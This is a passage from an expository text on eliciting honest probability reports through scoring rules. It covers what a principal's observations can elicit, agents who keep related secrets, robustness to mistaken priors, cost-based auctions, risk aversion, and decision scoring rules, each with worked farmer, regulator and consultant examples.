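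A principal who consults several agents also needs to know how confident they are. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, Bob tells Alice that the chance of rain is 80%, and Carol tells her it is 10%. If Bob has spent the day studying radar images and Carol has only glanced outside, Alice should give Bob's answer much more weight. With two observations of her own, Alice can ask Bob and Carol each for the probability of rain and the probability that the two observations will be the same.

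Suppose two laboratories begin by thinking every cure rate equally likely. One treats a single patient, who doesn't benefit, and then estimates that the next patient has a 1/3 chance of benefiting. The other treats ten patients, of whom seven benefit, and estimates 2/3. A regulator also asks each laboratory for the chance that two further patients will have the same result. The first says 0.67 and the second 0.59. A laboratory certain that the cure rate was 1/3, or certain that it was 2/3, would say 0.56, so the second laboratory is evidently closer to certainty. The regulator can work out from each laboratory's two answers how many patients it treated and how many benefited. Combining the data gives the next patient an 8/13 chance of benefiting, or about 0.62, whereas averaging the two estimates gives 0.5.

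To do this calculation, she must know what the laboratories believed beforehand and how they updated their beliefs. Frongillo and colleagues also assume that the agents' samples are independent given the true rate. If the first laboratory's patient was also one of the second laboratory's ten, she would count that patient twice.

### The median, the mode and the chance of passing a threshold

When the farmer could see the rainfall, she could elicit its median by itself but not its variance. When the regulator never sees the cure rate, results from two patients are enough to learn its variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to learn its median or mode. The third and fourth companies in the table show why two patients are not enough. Their most likely rates, which are also their medians, are 40% and 60%, yet they assign the same probability to every possible result for two patients.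 Their probabilities differ once there is a third patient, but other pairs of beliefs would still give identical probabilities.

Azrieli and colleagues prove that, when the parameter has finitely many possible values, an experiment that elicits the mode must elicit the whole belief. If an experiment does not elicit the whole belief, then two different beliefs imply the same outcome probabilities. Moving from one to the other adds probability to some parameter values and takes it from others without changing the outcome probabilities. From a belief that gives every value the same probability, a small move in that direction makes the mode the value that gains the most. A small move in the opposite direction makes the mode the value that the first move reduces the most. These two new beliefs have different modes but imply the same outcome probabilities, so no payment can elicit the mode. The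 argument for the median is similar, but starts from a belief whose median changes after a small move.

If the regulator knows that the rate θ must be one of n values, n − 1 patients are enough to elicit the whole belief. For example, if the drug can only help 20%, 50% or 80% of patients, the means of θ and θ² determine all three probabilities. But if the rate can take infinitely many values, no finite number of patients is enough. With infinitely many patients she could elicit the whole belief, but she could then also work out the rate herself.

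These limits are closely related to unbiased estimators. An unbiased estimator of a quantity is a number computed from the data whose average equals that quantity, whatever the parameter is. If one exists, the principal can elicit the agent's mean for the quantity by charging him the squared distance between his answer and the estimator. Azrieli and colleagues prove that when the experiment has finitely many outcomes, the principal can't elicit the mean without an unbiased estimator.

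With one patient, an estimator takes one value if the patient benefits and another if not, so its average is a straight line in θ and cannot equal θ² for every θ. With two patients, an estimator that is 1 if both benefit and 0 otherwise has an average of exactly θ².

This means the regulator can't elicit how likely the company thinks it is that the drug helps more than half of all patients, which she might well want to know. The honest answers of the third and fourth companies are 0.2 and 0.8. An unbiased estimator would need an average of 0 for every rate up to one half and 1 for every rate above it. With n patients, the average of any estimator is a polynomial in the rate θ, and no polynomial can jump from 0 to 1. More patients would let the regulator narrow down the answer, but she could never elicit it exactly.

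### When one observation is enough

A single observation with enough possible outcomes can reveal the agent's whole belief. In the "German tank problem", named after attempts to estimate German tank production in the Second World War, someone sees the serial number of one randomly chosen tank. If the factory has made θ tanks, numbered from 1 to θ, each number is equally likely.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.4 to a total of two tanks and 0.6 to a total of four. He must then give serial numbers 1 and 2 a probability of 0.35 each, and numbers 3 and 4 0.15 each. A total of n adds 1/n of its probability to every serial number up to n, so the principal can recover the total's probability by multiplying the drop in probability after number n by n. The drop of 0.2 after number 2 gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the drop of 0.15 after number 4 gives 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

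Azrieli and colleagues prove the same result with an unbiased estimator for whether the total is at most m. The estimator is 1 if the observed serial number is m or lower, −m if it is m + 1, and 0 if it is higher. If the total is at most m, the estimator is always 1. If the total is larger, m serial numbers give 1, one gives −m, and the rest give 0, so the average is 0. The payment only requires the average to be right, so this estimator works even though nobody would use it to estimate production. A statistician who saw number 11 would have to answer the question "Are there at most ten tanks?" with −10.

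The incentives can again be tiny. Suppose the principal adds up quadratic scores for all the serial numbers, and the agent shifts a probability of 0.1 from a total of 1,000 to a total of 1,001. The agent's expected payment falls by about one hundred-millionth. If the principal could see the total and scored it the same way, the agent would lose 0.02, two million times as much.

If the number of borrowers who default in a year follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, then checking that number is enough to elicit an agent's whole belief about the default rate.

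A single observation can also reveal several unknowns if the agent doesn't know in advance which case the principal will check. Suppose a patient's reduction in blood pressure is a straight-line function of age plus a random error. The company reports its mean for the line's starting point and slope. The regulator then picks a patient at random and charges the company the squared difference between the patient's actual reduction and the one the reported line gives for that age. Since any age might come up, the company has to get the whole line right. If it expects a reduction of 6 points at age 40 and 10 at age 60, the regulator learns that its mean for the slope is 0.2 points a year. If the result is yes-or-no instead, checking one patient is enough to elicit the company's mean chance of success at every age, even if that chance follows an unknown continuous curve.

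If the random errors follow a normal distribution, one patient's outcome is enough to elicit the company's whole belief about the line and the size of the errors. This works because the company's belief about the outcome at each age is a mixture of normal distributions, and different mixtures have different shapes, provided the possible means and variances are bounded. Without an assumption about the errors' shape, Azrieli and colleagues prove only that one observation is enough to elicit the mean coefficients. They state without proof that four are enough for the variances and covariances. Azrieli lists the paper on his website without a journal, so it may not have been peer reviewed. All these results assume that the principal's statistical model is correct. If she assumes the errors are normal and they aren't, she would misinterpret the report.

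### Evidence that teaches and evidence that elicits

Suppose the regulator's laboratory loses one result in ten and replaces it with the toss of a coin. It then records a benefit with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ. The data are now less useful for estimating the rate, but the regulator can still use them to elicit just as much from the company. If the company says that a recorded benefit has probability 0.68, the regulator subtracts 0.05 and divides by 0.9 to get the company's mean for the rate, 0.7. If the laboratory instead reversed each result with probability one half, it would record a benefit with probability 0.5 whatever the rate, and the regulator could not use the data to elicit anything about the rate.

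David Blackwell introduced the standard way to compare how informative data sources are. One source is more informative than another if someone with data from the first could imitate the second by adding noise. For example, the regulator could turn accurate records into faulty ones by tossing coins, but she couldn't do the reverse.

Azrieli and colleagues compare sources by what they elicit, which is closely related to Blackwell's comparison by informativeness. In both, each outcome probability of the worse source must be a weighted sum of the outcome probabilities of the better one. Blackwell's comparison requires the weights to be probabilities, because they describe how to add the noise, while the elicitation comparison allows any numbers, including negative ones. A more informative source therefore always elicits at least as much as a less informative one, but the less informative one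 may elicit just as much.

The regulator can also use the weights to adjust the payments. Under the quadratic score, a company that reports 0.7 receives 0.91 for a benefit and 0.51 otherwise. With the faulty records, she can pay about 0.93 and 0.49 instead. Every company then expects the same payment as before, which is 0.79 for a company with a mean of 0.7. She widens the gap between the payments because the faulty records make good and bad drugs look more alike.

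Better data don't necessarily make lying more expensive. If they leave the expected payment for honesty unchanged at every belief, and payments change smoothly with the report, the expected cost of each lie is unchanged too. As with probabilities, the curve of honest expected payments determines its tangents, which give a liar's expected payments. Suppose the regulator pays so that an honest company with mean m expects m². A company that reports a mean 0.1 too high then loses 0.01 in expectation, whether the regulator treats one patient or ten.

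### Limits on payments

The adjusted payments may fall outside the permitted range. With accurate records, a company that reports a 100% rate receives 1 for a benefit and 0 otherwise. With the faulty records, these payments become about 1.06 and −0.06, so the company would sometimes have to pay the regulator.

If payments can't be negative, she can't reproduce this incentive with the faulty records. When the records are accurate, a company that is certain the drug never works expects a payment of zero from that report, so it must also expect zero when they are faulty. But even if the drug never works, the faulty laboratory records a benefit 5% of the time and no benefit 95% of the time, so both payments would have to be zero. Every other company would then earn nothing from that report too. She can still elicit the mean, for instance by scoring the chance of a recorded benefit, but with weaker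 incentives.

Azrieli and colleagues show that ruling out negative payments also rules out negative weights. The comparison then becomes Blackwell's if every distribution of outcomes could follow from some belief about the parameter. Otherwise it can still differ from Blackwell's, even if payments also have a maximum. These limits matter when the payment is a chance of winning a fixed prize, a method that lets a principal elicit honest answers without assuming risk neutrality.

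Suppose exactly one of three treatments works. Test A identifies it half the time and otherwise comes back blank. Test B always rules out one of the two that don't work, chosen at random. Nobody could use test A to imitate test B, because a blank result gives no safe way to rule anything out. But a principal with test A can still match the expected payments of test B. Suppose some report pays 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9 when test B rules out the first, second or third treatment. The principal can pay 0.7 for a blank and 1, 0.5 or 0.4 if test A identifies the first, second or third. Under either test, the expected payment is 0.85 if the first treatment works, 0.6 if the second does and 0.55 if the third does. A similar calculation works for any payments between 0 and 1.

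Other restrictions can increase the number of observations a principal needs. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) considers payments that can't be negative and whose expected value must stay within a budget whenever the hypothesis under test is true. It also excludes a payment rule if another permitted rule never pays less and sometimes pays more. Eliciting a bounded mean takes only one observation when honesty is the sole aim, but two when all these requirements apply.

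In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the principal offers a menu of statistical tests, and the agent's choice reveals his private belief. The menu works like a scoring rule, but the principal can set only part of the payoff. The rest depends on how often each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis and how often it correctly rejects a false one.

### Taking the agent's profit

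Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can use correlated information to elicit honest bids and, under certain conditions, also take all of the bidders' expected profit. If one bidder's valuation of an item is related to the others', his bid indirectly reveals what he believes about their valuations. The seller can use this by making each bidder's payment depend on the other bids.

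This requires that no bidder's belief about the evidence be a mixture of other bidders' beliefs. Azrieli and colleagues point out that the condition fails when bidders may be unsure about the parameter. Suppose the regulator sells a licence for a fee that depends on one patient's result. One company is certain of a 20% rate, another is certain of an 80% rate, and a third thinks both equally likely. The first two would each gain $10 million from the licence, but the third would gain only $4 million because it doesn't know how much to produce.

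To sell to the third company, the regulator must offer a fee schedule under which that company expects to pay no more than $4 million. The third company's expected fee is the average of what the other two would expect to pay under the same schedule. At least one of them would also expect to pay no more than $4 million, and could keep at least $6 million by choosing that schedule. The regulator therefore can't take the full profit from all three companies, even though the quadratic score would get each of them to report its expected rate honestly.

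## What happens when the agent keeps a related secret?

In the drug example, the company was willing to report its whole belief, and only the regulator's data limited what she could learn. Other agents keep some of their information secret. Suppose the farmer wants to know whether the air pressure on a nearby hill is falling or steady. The forecaster can find out by walking up and reading a barometer, which takes time. He also has a satellite picture that shows whether the sky out at sea is cloudy or clear, but he sells it to other customers and won't tell the farmer what it shows. She never sees the barometer, but she will see whether it rains tomorrow.

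The picture and the reading both affect the chance of rain. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Picture | Reading | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Falling | 0.9 |
| Cloud | Steady | 0.6 |
| Clear | Falling | 0.4 |
| Clear | Steady | 0.1 |

This invented example has the same structure as the problem Zohar and Rosenschein study. They call the reading X, the secret S and the later observation Ω. They assume both sides know all the probabilities, so the farmer knows what each picture would mean for the weather but not which picture the forecaster has.

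### What the payments must achieve

Let u(ω, x) be what the farmer pays if the forecaster reports a reading of x and she then observes outcome ω. The payment can't depend on the forecaster's secret s, because she never learns it. But it must meet three requirements for a forecaster who knows s.

The first is truth-telling. Once he has read the barometer, the true reading must have a higher expected payment than any other:

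Σ P(ω | x, s) × [u(ω, x) − u(ω, x′)] > 0 for every reading x and every lie x′,

where the sum runs over the outcomes ω. The second is participation: his expected payment for honest reports must exceed c, the cost of finding out the reading. The third is effort. He could stay at home and name a reading at random, so his expected payment for honest reports, minus c, must exceed what he would expect from any such guess.

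Truth-telling is the only difficult requirement, because the farmer can meet the other two by scaling and shifting the payments, as she did to get the forecaster to study his charts. If truth-telling holds for every reading, honest reports earn some amount d more on average than any fixed guess, so she has to multiply the payments by more than c/d. This shows that suitable payments exist, though Zohar and Rosenschein point out that they may not be the cheapest.

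### If the forecaster reveals everything

If the forecaster agreed to reveal the picture as well, he would have four possible reports. Zohar and Rosenschein prove that some payment makes honesty strictly best in this case if and only if no two combinations of reading and secret lead to the same outcome probabilities. In their formula for the payments, the farmer lists the outcome probabilities, such as (0.9, 0.1) for cloud and falling pressure, and divides each by the list's length as a vector, √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.906. She then pays 0.99 if it rains and 0.11 if it stays dry.

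| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment if the truth is cloud and steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, falling | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Cloud, steady | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Clear, falling | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Clear, steady | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

If we draw each list of probabilities as an arrow, the forecaster's expected payment is the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle between it and the reported arrow. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so he does best to report the truth. Statisticians call this payment the spherical score.

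The condition on outcome probabilities is slightly stricter than the farmer needs. If falling pressure meant the same chance of rain under either picture, no payment could get the forecaster to reveal the picture after that reading, but the farmer would still learn the reading. She has a problem only if two combinations of reading and picture give the same chance of rain but have different readings.

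### One threshold for four cases

If the forecaster keeps the picture secret, the farmer can pay only for the answers "falling" and "steady". Each answer's expected payment follows a straight line as the chance of rain changes, and the two lines cross at most once. So whatever she pays, one answer earns the forecaster more above some threshold for the chance of rain, and the other earns more below it. But as the chance of rain drops from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the true answer goes from "falling" to "steady", back to "falling" and back to "steady". No single threshold can make the true answer earn more in all four cases.

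Suppose she pays $1 for "falling" if it rains, nothing for "falling" if it stays dry, and 75 cents for "steady" whatever happens.

| Picture and reading | Expected payment for "falling" | Payment for "steady" | What he says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, falling | $0.90 | $0.75 | "Falling" (true) |
| Cloud, steady | $0.60 | $0.75 | "Steady" (true) |
| Clear, falling | $0.40 | $0.75 | "Steady" (false) |
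| Clear, steady | $0.10 | $0.75 | "Steady" (true) |

He is honest in three of the four cases. He tells the truth whenever there is cloud, but if the sky is clear, he says "steady" whatever the barometer shows. Paying 25 cents for "steady" instead would make him honest whenever the sky is clear, but he would then always say "falling" when there is cloud. No payment makes him honest in all four cases. Zohar and Rosenschein illustrate the same conflict with a drawing in which a line can separate the two true answers under either secret, but no single line separates them under both.

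With the threshold at 0.75, the farmer actually learns whether the forecaster puts the chance of rain above or below 75%. If he says "falling", she knows the pressure is falling, but she also learns that the picture shows cloud. If he says "steady", there is still a one-third chance that the pressure is falling. So the payment doesn't always get her the reading or keep his secret.

The effort requirement can also be met for only one picture. When there is cloud, honest reports earn the forecaster 82.5 cents on average and either guess earns him 75, so reading the barometer gains him 7.5 cents. If the walk up the hill costs him $3, the farmer can multiply the payments by 50 to raise the gain to $3.75. When the sky is clear, the forecaster would say "steady" after either reading, so he has no reason to make the walk, however large the payments are.

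She can avoid paying him for staying at home by subtracting $37.50 from every payment. "Steady" then pays nothing, and "falling" pays $12.50 if it rains and costs him $37.50 if it doesn't. If the picture shows cloud, he expects a profit of 75 cents after the cost of the walk. If she subtracted $38 instead, he would still expect a profit of 25 cents if it showed cloud, but if it showed a clear sky he would expect to lose at least 50 cents and would turn down the job. Every reading she bought would be honest, but she would learn what the picture showed from whether he accepted.

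### Why more answers don't help

The farmer could offer more than two answers, for example by letting the forecaster say "falling" in two ways. To be honest in all four cases, the forecaster needs four answers. If one answer were strictly best for him at both 0.9 and 0.4, it would also be strictly best at every chance in between, including 0.6, where the pressure is steady. The two cases with falling pressure therefore need different answers, and so do the two with steady pressure, because 0.4 lies between 0.6 and 0.1. But if each case has its own answer, the forecaster's answer reveals the picture.

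Three answers are no better than two for finding out the reading. Two neighbouring cases, which always have different readings, would still have to share an answer, so the farmer's best guess would still be right three times out of four.

### When the secret does no harm

A secret doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose the forecaster were willing to sell the picture but wanted to keep the barometer reading to himself. The chance of rain is 0.9 or 0.6 if the picture shows cloud, and 0.4 or 0.1 if it shows a clear sky, so it is above 0.5 only when there is cloud. The farmer can therefore buy the picture by paying $1 for "cloud" if it rains and $1 for "clear" if it stays dry. With these probabilities she can't buy the reading without the picture, because the reading changes the chance of rain by only 0.3, while the picture changes it by 0.5 whichever reading he has.

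She might also find a better outcome to check than rain. Suppose falling pressure gives an 80% chance of strong wind tomorrow and steady pressure gives 30%, whatever the picture shows. She can then pay $1 for "falling" if it is windy and $1 for "steady" if it is calm. The forecaster will report the pressure honestly whichever picture he has, and his answer won't reveal which one it is.

With two possible readings, suitable payments exist for every secret unless some mixture of the cases with one reading has the same outcome probabilities as some mixture of the cases with the other, as in the rain example, where 0.6 is a mixture of 0.9 and 0.4. With three or more readings, separating each pair of answers is not enough, because the payments must also be consistent with each other. For example, the difference between the payments for "falling" and "rising" must equal the difference between "falling"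 and "steady" plus the difference between "steady" and "rising". The same difficulty arose in the question about the wet weekend, where every group of beliefs was convex but no payment could separate them all.

### Two ways to measure success

When no payment works for every secret, Zohar and Rosenschein look for one that works as often as possible. If the principal will buy only once, they maximize the probability that the payment makes the agent report the true reading, taken over all combinations of reading and secret. If the principal will buy repeatedly from an agent whose secret stays the same, they maximize the probability that the agent has a secret for which he reports every reading honestly. For the 75-cent payment, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2.

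The two measures can favour different payments. Suppose instead that 90% of pictures show cloud and that the pressure is falling 95% of the time, whatever the picture shows. If "steady" pays 75 cents, the forecaster tells the truth whenever the picture shows cloud, and also when it shows clear sky and the pressure is steady. The measure is 0.905 for a single purchase and 0.9 for repeated purchases. Paying 25 cents raises the first to 0.955 but lowers the second to 0.1.

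The higher figure is misleading. With 25 cents for "steady", a forecaster who sees cloud always says "falling", which is true 95% of the time. He has no reason to check the barometer, however large the payments, because the reading wouldn't change his answer. Scaling up the payments can make checking worthwhile only for secrets under which he reports every reading honestly. The measure for repeated purchases is therefore the safer guide, even for a principal who buys once.

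### Why the best payment is hard to find

Given a list of the secrets the payment should work for, the principal can quickly find suitable payments, or show that none exist, because the truth-telling requirements form a linear program. Linear programs are optimisation problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Choosing which secrets to give up on is much harder. Zohar and Rosenschein prove that deciding whether a payment can reach a given level of confidence is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

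Their proof for repeated purchases starts from a problem called Independent Set. Suppose a host has a list of people, some of whom have quarrelled, and wants to invite as many as possible without inviting both sides of any quarrel. Deciding whether a group of a given size exists is NP-complete. To turn this into a problem about payments, each person on the list becomes an equally likely secret. Each quarrel gets two readings and two outcomes of its own. If Ann and Bob have quarrelled, the outcomes after their two readings are as follows:

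| Agent's secret | After the first reading | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | The first outcome is certain | Both outcomes are equally likely |
| Bob | Both outcomes are equally likely | The second outcome is certain |
| Anyone else | The first outcome is certain | The second outcome is certain |

An agent with the secret "Ann" who sees the second reading has the same beliefs about the outcome as an agent with the secret "Bob" who sees the first. Both expect the same amounts from any payment rule, so no rule can make both of them honest. The principal therefore has to give up either "Ann" or "Bob", just as the host can't invite both people.

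The principal can also construct payments that work for any group without a quarrel. If Ann is in the group, the principal pays 1 for reporting the first reading if the first outcome occurs, and 0.71 for reporting the second reading if either outcome occurs. An agent with Ann's secret then expects 1 from the truth and 0.71 from a lie after the first reading, and 0.71 from the truth and 0.5 from a lie after the second. An agent with any other secret except Bob's is also honest. The highest confidence is therefore the size of the largest group the host can invite, divided by the number of people on the list. If Ann and Carol have each quarrelled with Bob but not with each other, the largest group is Ann and Carol, and the highest confidence is 2/3.

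The proof also shows that, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a payment with any fixed fraction of the best possible confidence, even one hundredth. For single purchases, Zohar and Rosenschein sketch a proof that the decision problem is also NP-complete. It starts from the problem of placing a flat boundary so that as many points as possible from two sets lie on the correct sides.

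These are worst-case results. The construction uses two readings and two outcomes for every quarrel, so we can conclude little from it about a farmer who asks about one barometer and checks only whether it rains.

### Two algorithms

Zohar and Rosenschein give two ways to find the best payment for repeated purchases. The simpler one tries every set of secrets, uses a linear program to check whether some payment works for the whole set, and keeps the set with the highest total probability. If |S|, |X| and |Ω| are the numbers of secrets, readings and outcomes, the running time is at most about

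2^|S| × a polynomial in |S||X||Ω|.

Ten secrets require 1,024 linear programs, but thirty require more than a billion.

The other algorithm works with the payments directly. For any two answers, the forecaster cares only about the difference between what they pay in each outcome. Each combination of reading and secret divides the possible differences into those that favour one answer and those that favour the other, with a flat boundary between them. Together, the boundaries cut the space of differences into cells, and the forecaster's choices are the same throughout each cell. The algorithm lists the cells, tries every way of assigning a cell to each pair of answers, and uses a linear program to check whether the assignment is consistent. Its running time is at most about

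(|X||S|)^(|X|²|Ω|) × a polynomial in the number of cells.

The number of secrets no longer appears in the exponent, so this method suits problems with many secrets but few readings and outcomes.

Suppose the forecaster could have any of thirty pictures instead of two. There would then be sixty combinations of picture and reading, each with its own chance of rain. Only two things about a payment matter, where it puts the threshold among those sixty chances and which answer is best above it, so there are only 120 possibilities to compare. The first algorithm would have to check over a billion sets of pictures. The general formula gives far too high a figure in this case. Its first factor is 60⁸, about 170 trillion, mainly because it counts the comparison between each ordered pair of answers as a separate choice.

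### If the principal has the wrong probabilities

The least realistic assumption is that the farmer knows exactly what the forecaster believes about rain for every picture and reading. The forecaster may have learnt from different data, and payments designed for the wrong probabilities may reward lies. In *Robust Mechanisms for Information Elicitation*, Zohar and Rosenschein (2006) look for payments that keep the agent honest even if his beliefs differ slightly from the principal's. They show how to find such payments in polynomial time when the agent has no secret.

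In the barometer example, suppose the farmer knows that the picture shows cloud, but the forecaster's true beliefs about rain may each differ from 0.9 and 0.6 by up to e. The 75-cent payment keeps the forecaster honest as long as e is less than 0.15, but his gain from reading the barometer may fall from 7.5 cents to as little as (0.15 − e)/2 dollars. If e is 0.1, the gain may be only 2.5 cents, so the multiplier on the payments must be three times as large as before to ensure that he makes the effort. If e is 0.14, it must be fifteen times as large. Once e reaches 0.15, no payment is sure to work, because a forecaster who thinks rain has a 75% chance could have seen either reading.

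The journal version of both 2006 papers, *Mechanisms for information elicitation* (2008), treats small errors and secrets as two forms of the same uncertainty. If the agent's beliefs are close to the principal's, she can find robust payments efficiently. If he might hold one of several quite different beliefs, finding or even approximating the best payment is as hard as it was with secrets, because a different belief has the same effect on payments as a secret. For example, one forecaster might have learnt that falling pressure means a 90% chance of rain and steady pressure a 60% chance, while another learnt that the chances are 40% and 10%. The farmer then faces the original problem even if neither forecaster has anything to hide. She could ask which probabilities her forecaster uses, but a forecaster with a real secret would refuse to answer.

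*Mechanisms for information elicitation* also covers payments that elicit how confident the seller is in his information. Suppose the barometer is hard to read, and the forecaster is only 80% sure that the pressure is falling. If the farmer knows there is cloud, she can pay the quadratic score for his chance of rain. He will answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and she can work out his 80% confidence from that. If he keeps the picture secret, no payment for a confidence rating alone can work in every case, because a rating of 100% or 0% answers the original question about the reading.

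### Small errors and private priors

Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, give an example in which a very small error makes lying profitable. A website pays buyers to review a product and sets each payment by comparing the review with another buyer's. The other review plays the role of rain in the barometer example. The website thinks the product is good with probability 0.8. Buyers have a good experience with a good product 90% of the time and with a bad one 20% of the time. A buyer can gain 5% of the product's price by lying, perhaps because a seller rewards favourable reviews.

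For a product that costs $100, the cheapest payments that keep buyers honest are about $8.30 if both reviews are favourable, $15 if both are unfavourable and nothing if they disagree. Suppose a buyer initially thought the product was good with probability 0.82, instead of the 0.8 the website assumes, and then had a bad experience. She expects about $8.20 from an honest review and $8.70 from a false one, including the $5 she gains by lying. The payments fail so easily because the website has made them as low as possible, so even a buyer who shares its beliefs exactly expects to gain barely more from honesty than from lying after a bad experience.

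The website could ask buyers what they believed beforehand and adjust the payments to match, but Jurca and Faltings show that a buyer can exploit this too. A buyer who started at 0.82 and had a bad experience expects $8.79 if she reports both truthfully, but $17.56, including the $5, if she claims she started at 0.11 and writes a favourable review. After her bad experience, she thinks the product is good with a probability of about 0.36, as would someone who started at 0.11 and had a good experience. Because their beliefs now match, she can pass as that other buyer whenever doing so earns her more.

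Buyers could state their beliefs before the purchase, when they don't yet know which false belief will help them. This removes the problem, but it requires an intermediary between buyer and seller, delays the purchase and gives buyers more to report. Jurca and Faltings instead compute payments that work for every belief within a chosen distance of the website's. This is reasonable if buyers mostly rely on the website's published ratings. But Jurca and Faltings later wrote, in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (2011), that such payments tolerate only small differences in belief and can require vastly higher rewards.

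That later paper also proves that if the principal doesn't know the agents' prior beliefs at all, no payment based on comparing answers can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Suppose Ann begins as if she had heard of two good experiences with a product and three bad ones, and then has a good one. Bob begins as if he had heard of three good and two bad, and then has a bad one. Each has now counted three good and three bad, so both give the next buyer a 50% chance of a good experience. If the payment depends only on what they say and on the next buyer's review, any given answer has the same expected payment for both of them. They therefore have the same best answer, although their honest answers are different.

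A farmer who knows nothing about the forecaster's beliefs is in a similar position if she asks only about the barometer, since a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance might have seen either reading. If she checks only whether it rains, she can elicit his chance of rain but, as Azrieli and colleagues showed, nothing more. She would need to know the probabilities in the table to work out the reading from his answer, but then his answer would also reveal the picture.

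### Unknown costs and capped payments

To scale the payments so that they reward effort, the farmer also needs to know roughly how much the walk costs the forecaster. If she multiplies them by 50, he gains $3.75 by reading the barometer, which is enough if the walk costs him $3 but not if it costs $4. *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, by Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, notes that earlier methods, including Zohar and Rosenschein's, depend on knowing this cost.

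They propose an auction for a principal who can choose between several agents. Each agent states his costs, and the principal hires the cheapest but sets his payments as if he had the second-lowest costs. If two forecasters would need $3 and $5 to produce the forecast she wants, she hires the first, who expects to receive $5, a profit of $2. He can't raise his payment by overstating his costs, because the costs he states affect only whether she hires him. This assumes that the forecaster who is cheapest at one level of precision is also cheapest at every other. It also assumes that he has no related secret, so an auction for barometer readings would still leave the farmer with the problem of the picture.

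A limit on payments can make scaling impossible. Suppose the farmer can't pay less than zero or more than $1. When there is cloud, her strongest incentive is to pay $1 for "falling" if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and 67 cents for "steady" if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster then gains 10 cents by reading the barometer, compared with 7.5 cents under the earlier payment. If the walk costs $3, she must be able to pay at least $30. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies a principal who has such a limit and only partly knows what information the agent could acquire. It looks for the payment that maximizes the agent's gain from learning more in the worst case, and finds that the quadratic and logarithmic scores are each best under different conditions.

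Scaling and shifting may also distort the answers if the forecaster dislikes risk. Under the original payments, "steady" offers a guaranteed 75 cents and "falling" is a gamble. If the forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, he prefers the gamble only when the chance of rain is above 0.87. He would still be honest at 0.9, but only by a very small margin. Adding $3 to every payment would move the threshold back to about 0.76, so adding a fixed amount can now change which answer he prefers.

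*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how the farmer can correct for this by choosing payments that give him the intended levels of satisfaction. If she pays 56 cents for "steady" instead of 75, the square root of the payment in dollars is about 0.75, and the threshold returns to where she wanted it. To do this, she has to know how much he dislikes risk.

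## Can an agent be asked about a choice without distorting it?

A manager can fund one of two projects. A consultant thinks project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1. The manager asks him for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one, and pays him the quadratic score for that project. She never finds out how the other project would have turned out.

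If the consultant is honest, she funds A and he expects to earn 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If he calls A hopeless and tells the truth about B, she funds B and he expects to earn 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. He earns more from the bad project because its result is easier to predict. His answers determine which project he will be tested on, whereas the forecaster couldn't affect Saturday's weather when the farmer asked him how likely rain was on Sunday if Saturday was wet.

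Hanson proposed "decision markets", with a separate conditional market for each option, to advise decision makers. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Othman and Sandholm with first pointing out, in 2010, that such markets can reward bad advice.

### Choosing every option with some probability

The manager can keep the quadratic score if she sometimes funds the project that looks worse. Suppose she announces that she will fund the better-looking project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and that she will divide the consultant's score by the probability of the choice she makes. If he is honest, he expects

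0.9 × (0.76 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 ÷ 0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

If he says that A has no chance, his expected score for A falls to 0.40 and his total to 1.31. The probabilities cancel, so he expects the same total as if she tested both forecasts. The manager can make this correction because she sets the probabilities herself, but the farmer couldn't correct her conditional payment this way because she didn't know the probability of a wet Saturday.

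Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, found every payment that works for a given way of turning reports into choices. Let P be the table of reported probabilities for each outcome under each option, and let Dᵢ(P) be the probability that the principal then chooses option i. If she chooses i and outcome o follows, she pays

G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′ᵢₒ(P) ÷ Dᵢ(P),

where G is a convex function of the whole table, G′(P) is the list of its slopes, and G′ᵢₒ(P) is the slope for that option and outcome. This is the tangent construction again, with one term divided by the probability of the choice. If the principal will certainly reject an option, the slopes for that option must be zero, because she will see nothing that could test what the agent said about it. To make honesty strictly best for every option, she must therefore give every option some chance, as Chen, Kash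 and colleagues emphasise in a 2014 successor to the paper.

Funding B, the worse project, one time in ten lowers the manager's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55, and she may owe the consultant as much as 10. If she funds B only one time in a hundred, her chance of success falls by 0.005, but she may owe 100. She also has to keep her promise to sometimes fund B, even though she would rather fund A for certain once she has read an honest report.

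Some ways of choosing avoid the large payments. In an example from Chen and Kash, the principal chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the consultant reports a for project A and b for project B, the principal pays him 2(a + b) − a² − b² after a success and −(a² + b²) after a failure, whichever project she funded. With honest reports of 0.6 and 0.1, the payments are 1.03 and −0.37, and neither side ever pays the other more than 2. But she now funds B one time in seven, which lowers her chance of success to 0.53.

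### Asking only for a recommendation

A manager who always wants to fund the better project can instead add a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score if the funded project succeeds.

| Project funded | Expected quadratic score | Expected score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| B | 0.91 | 1.01 |

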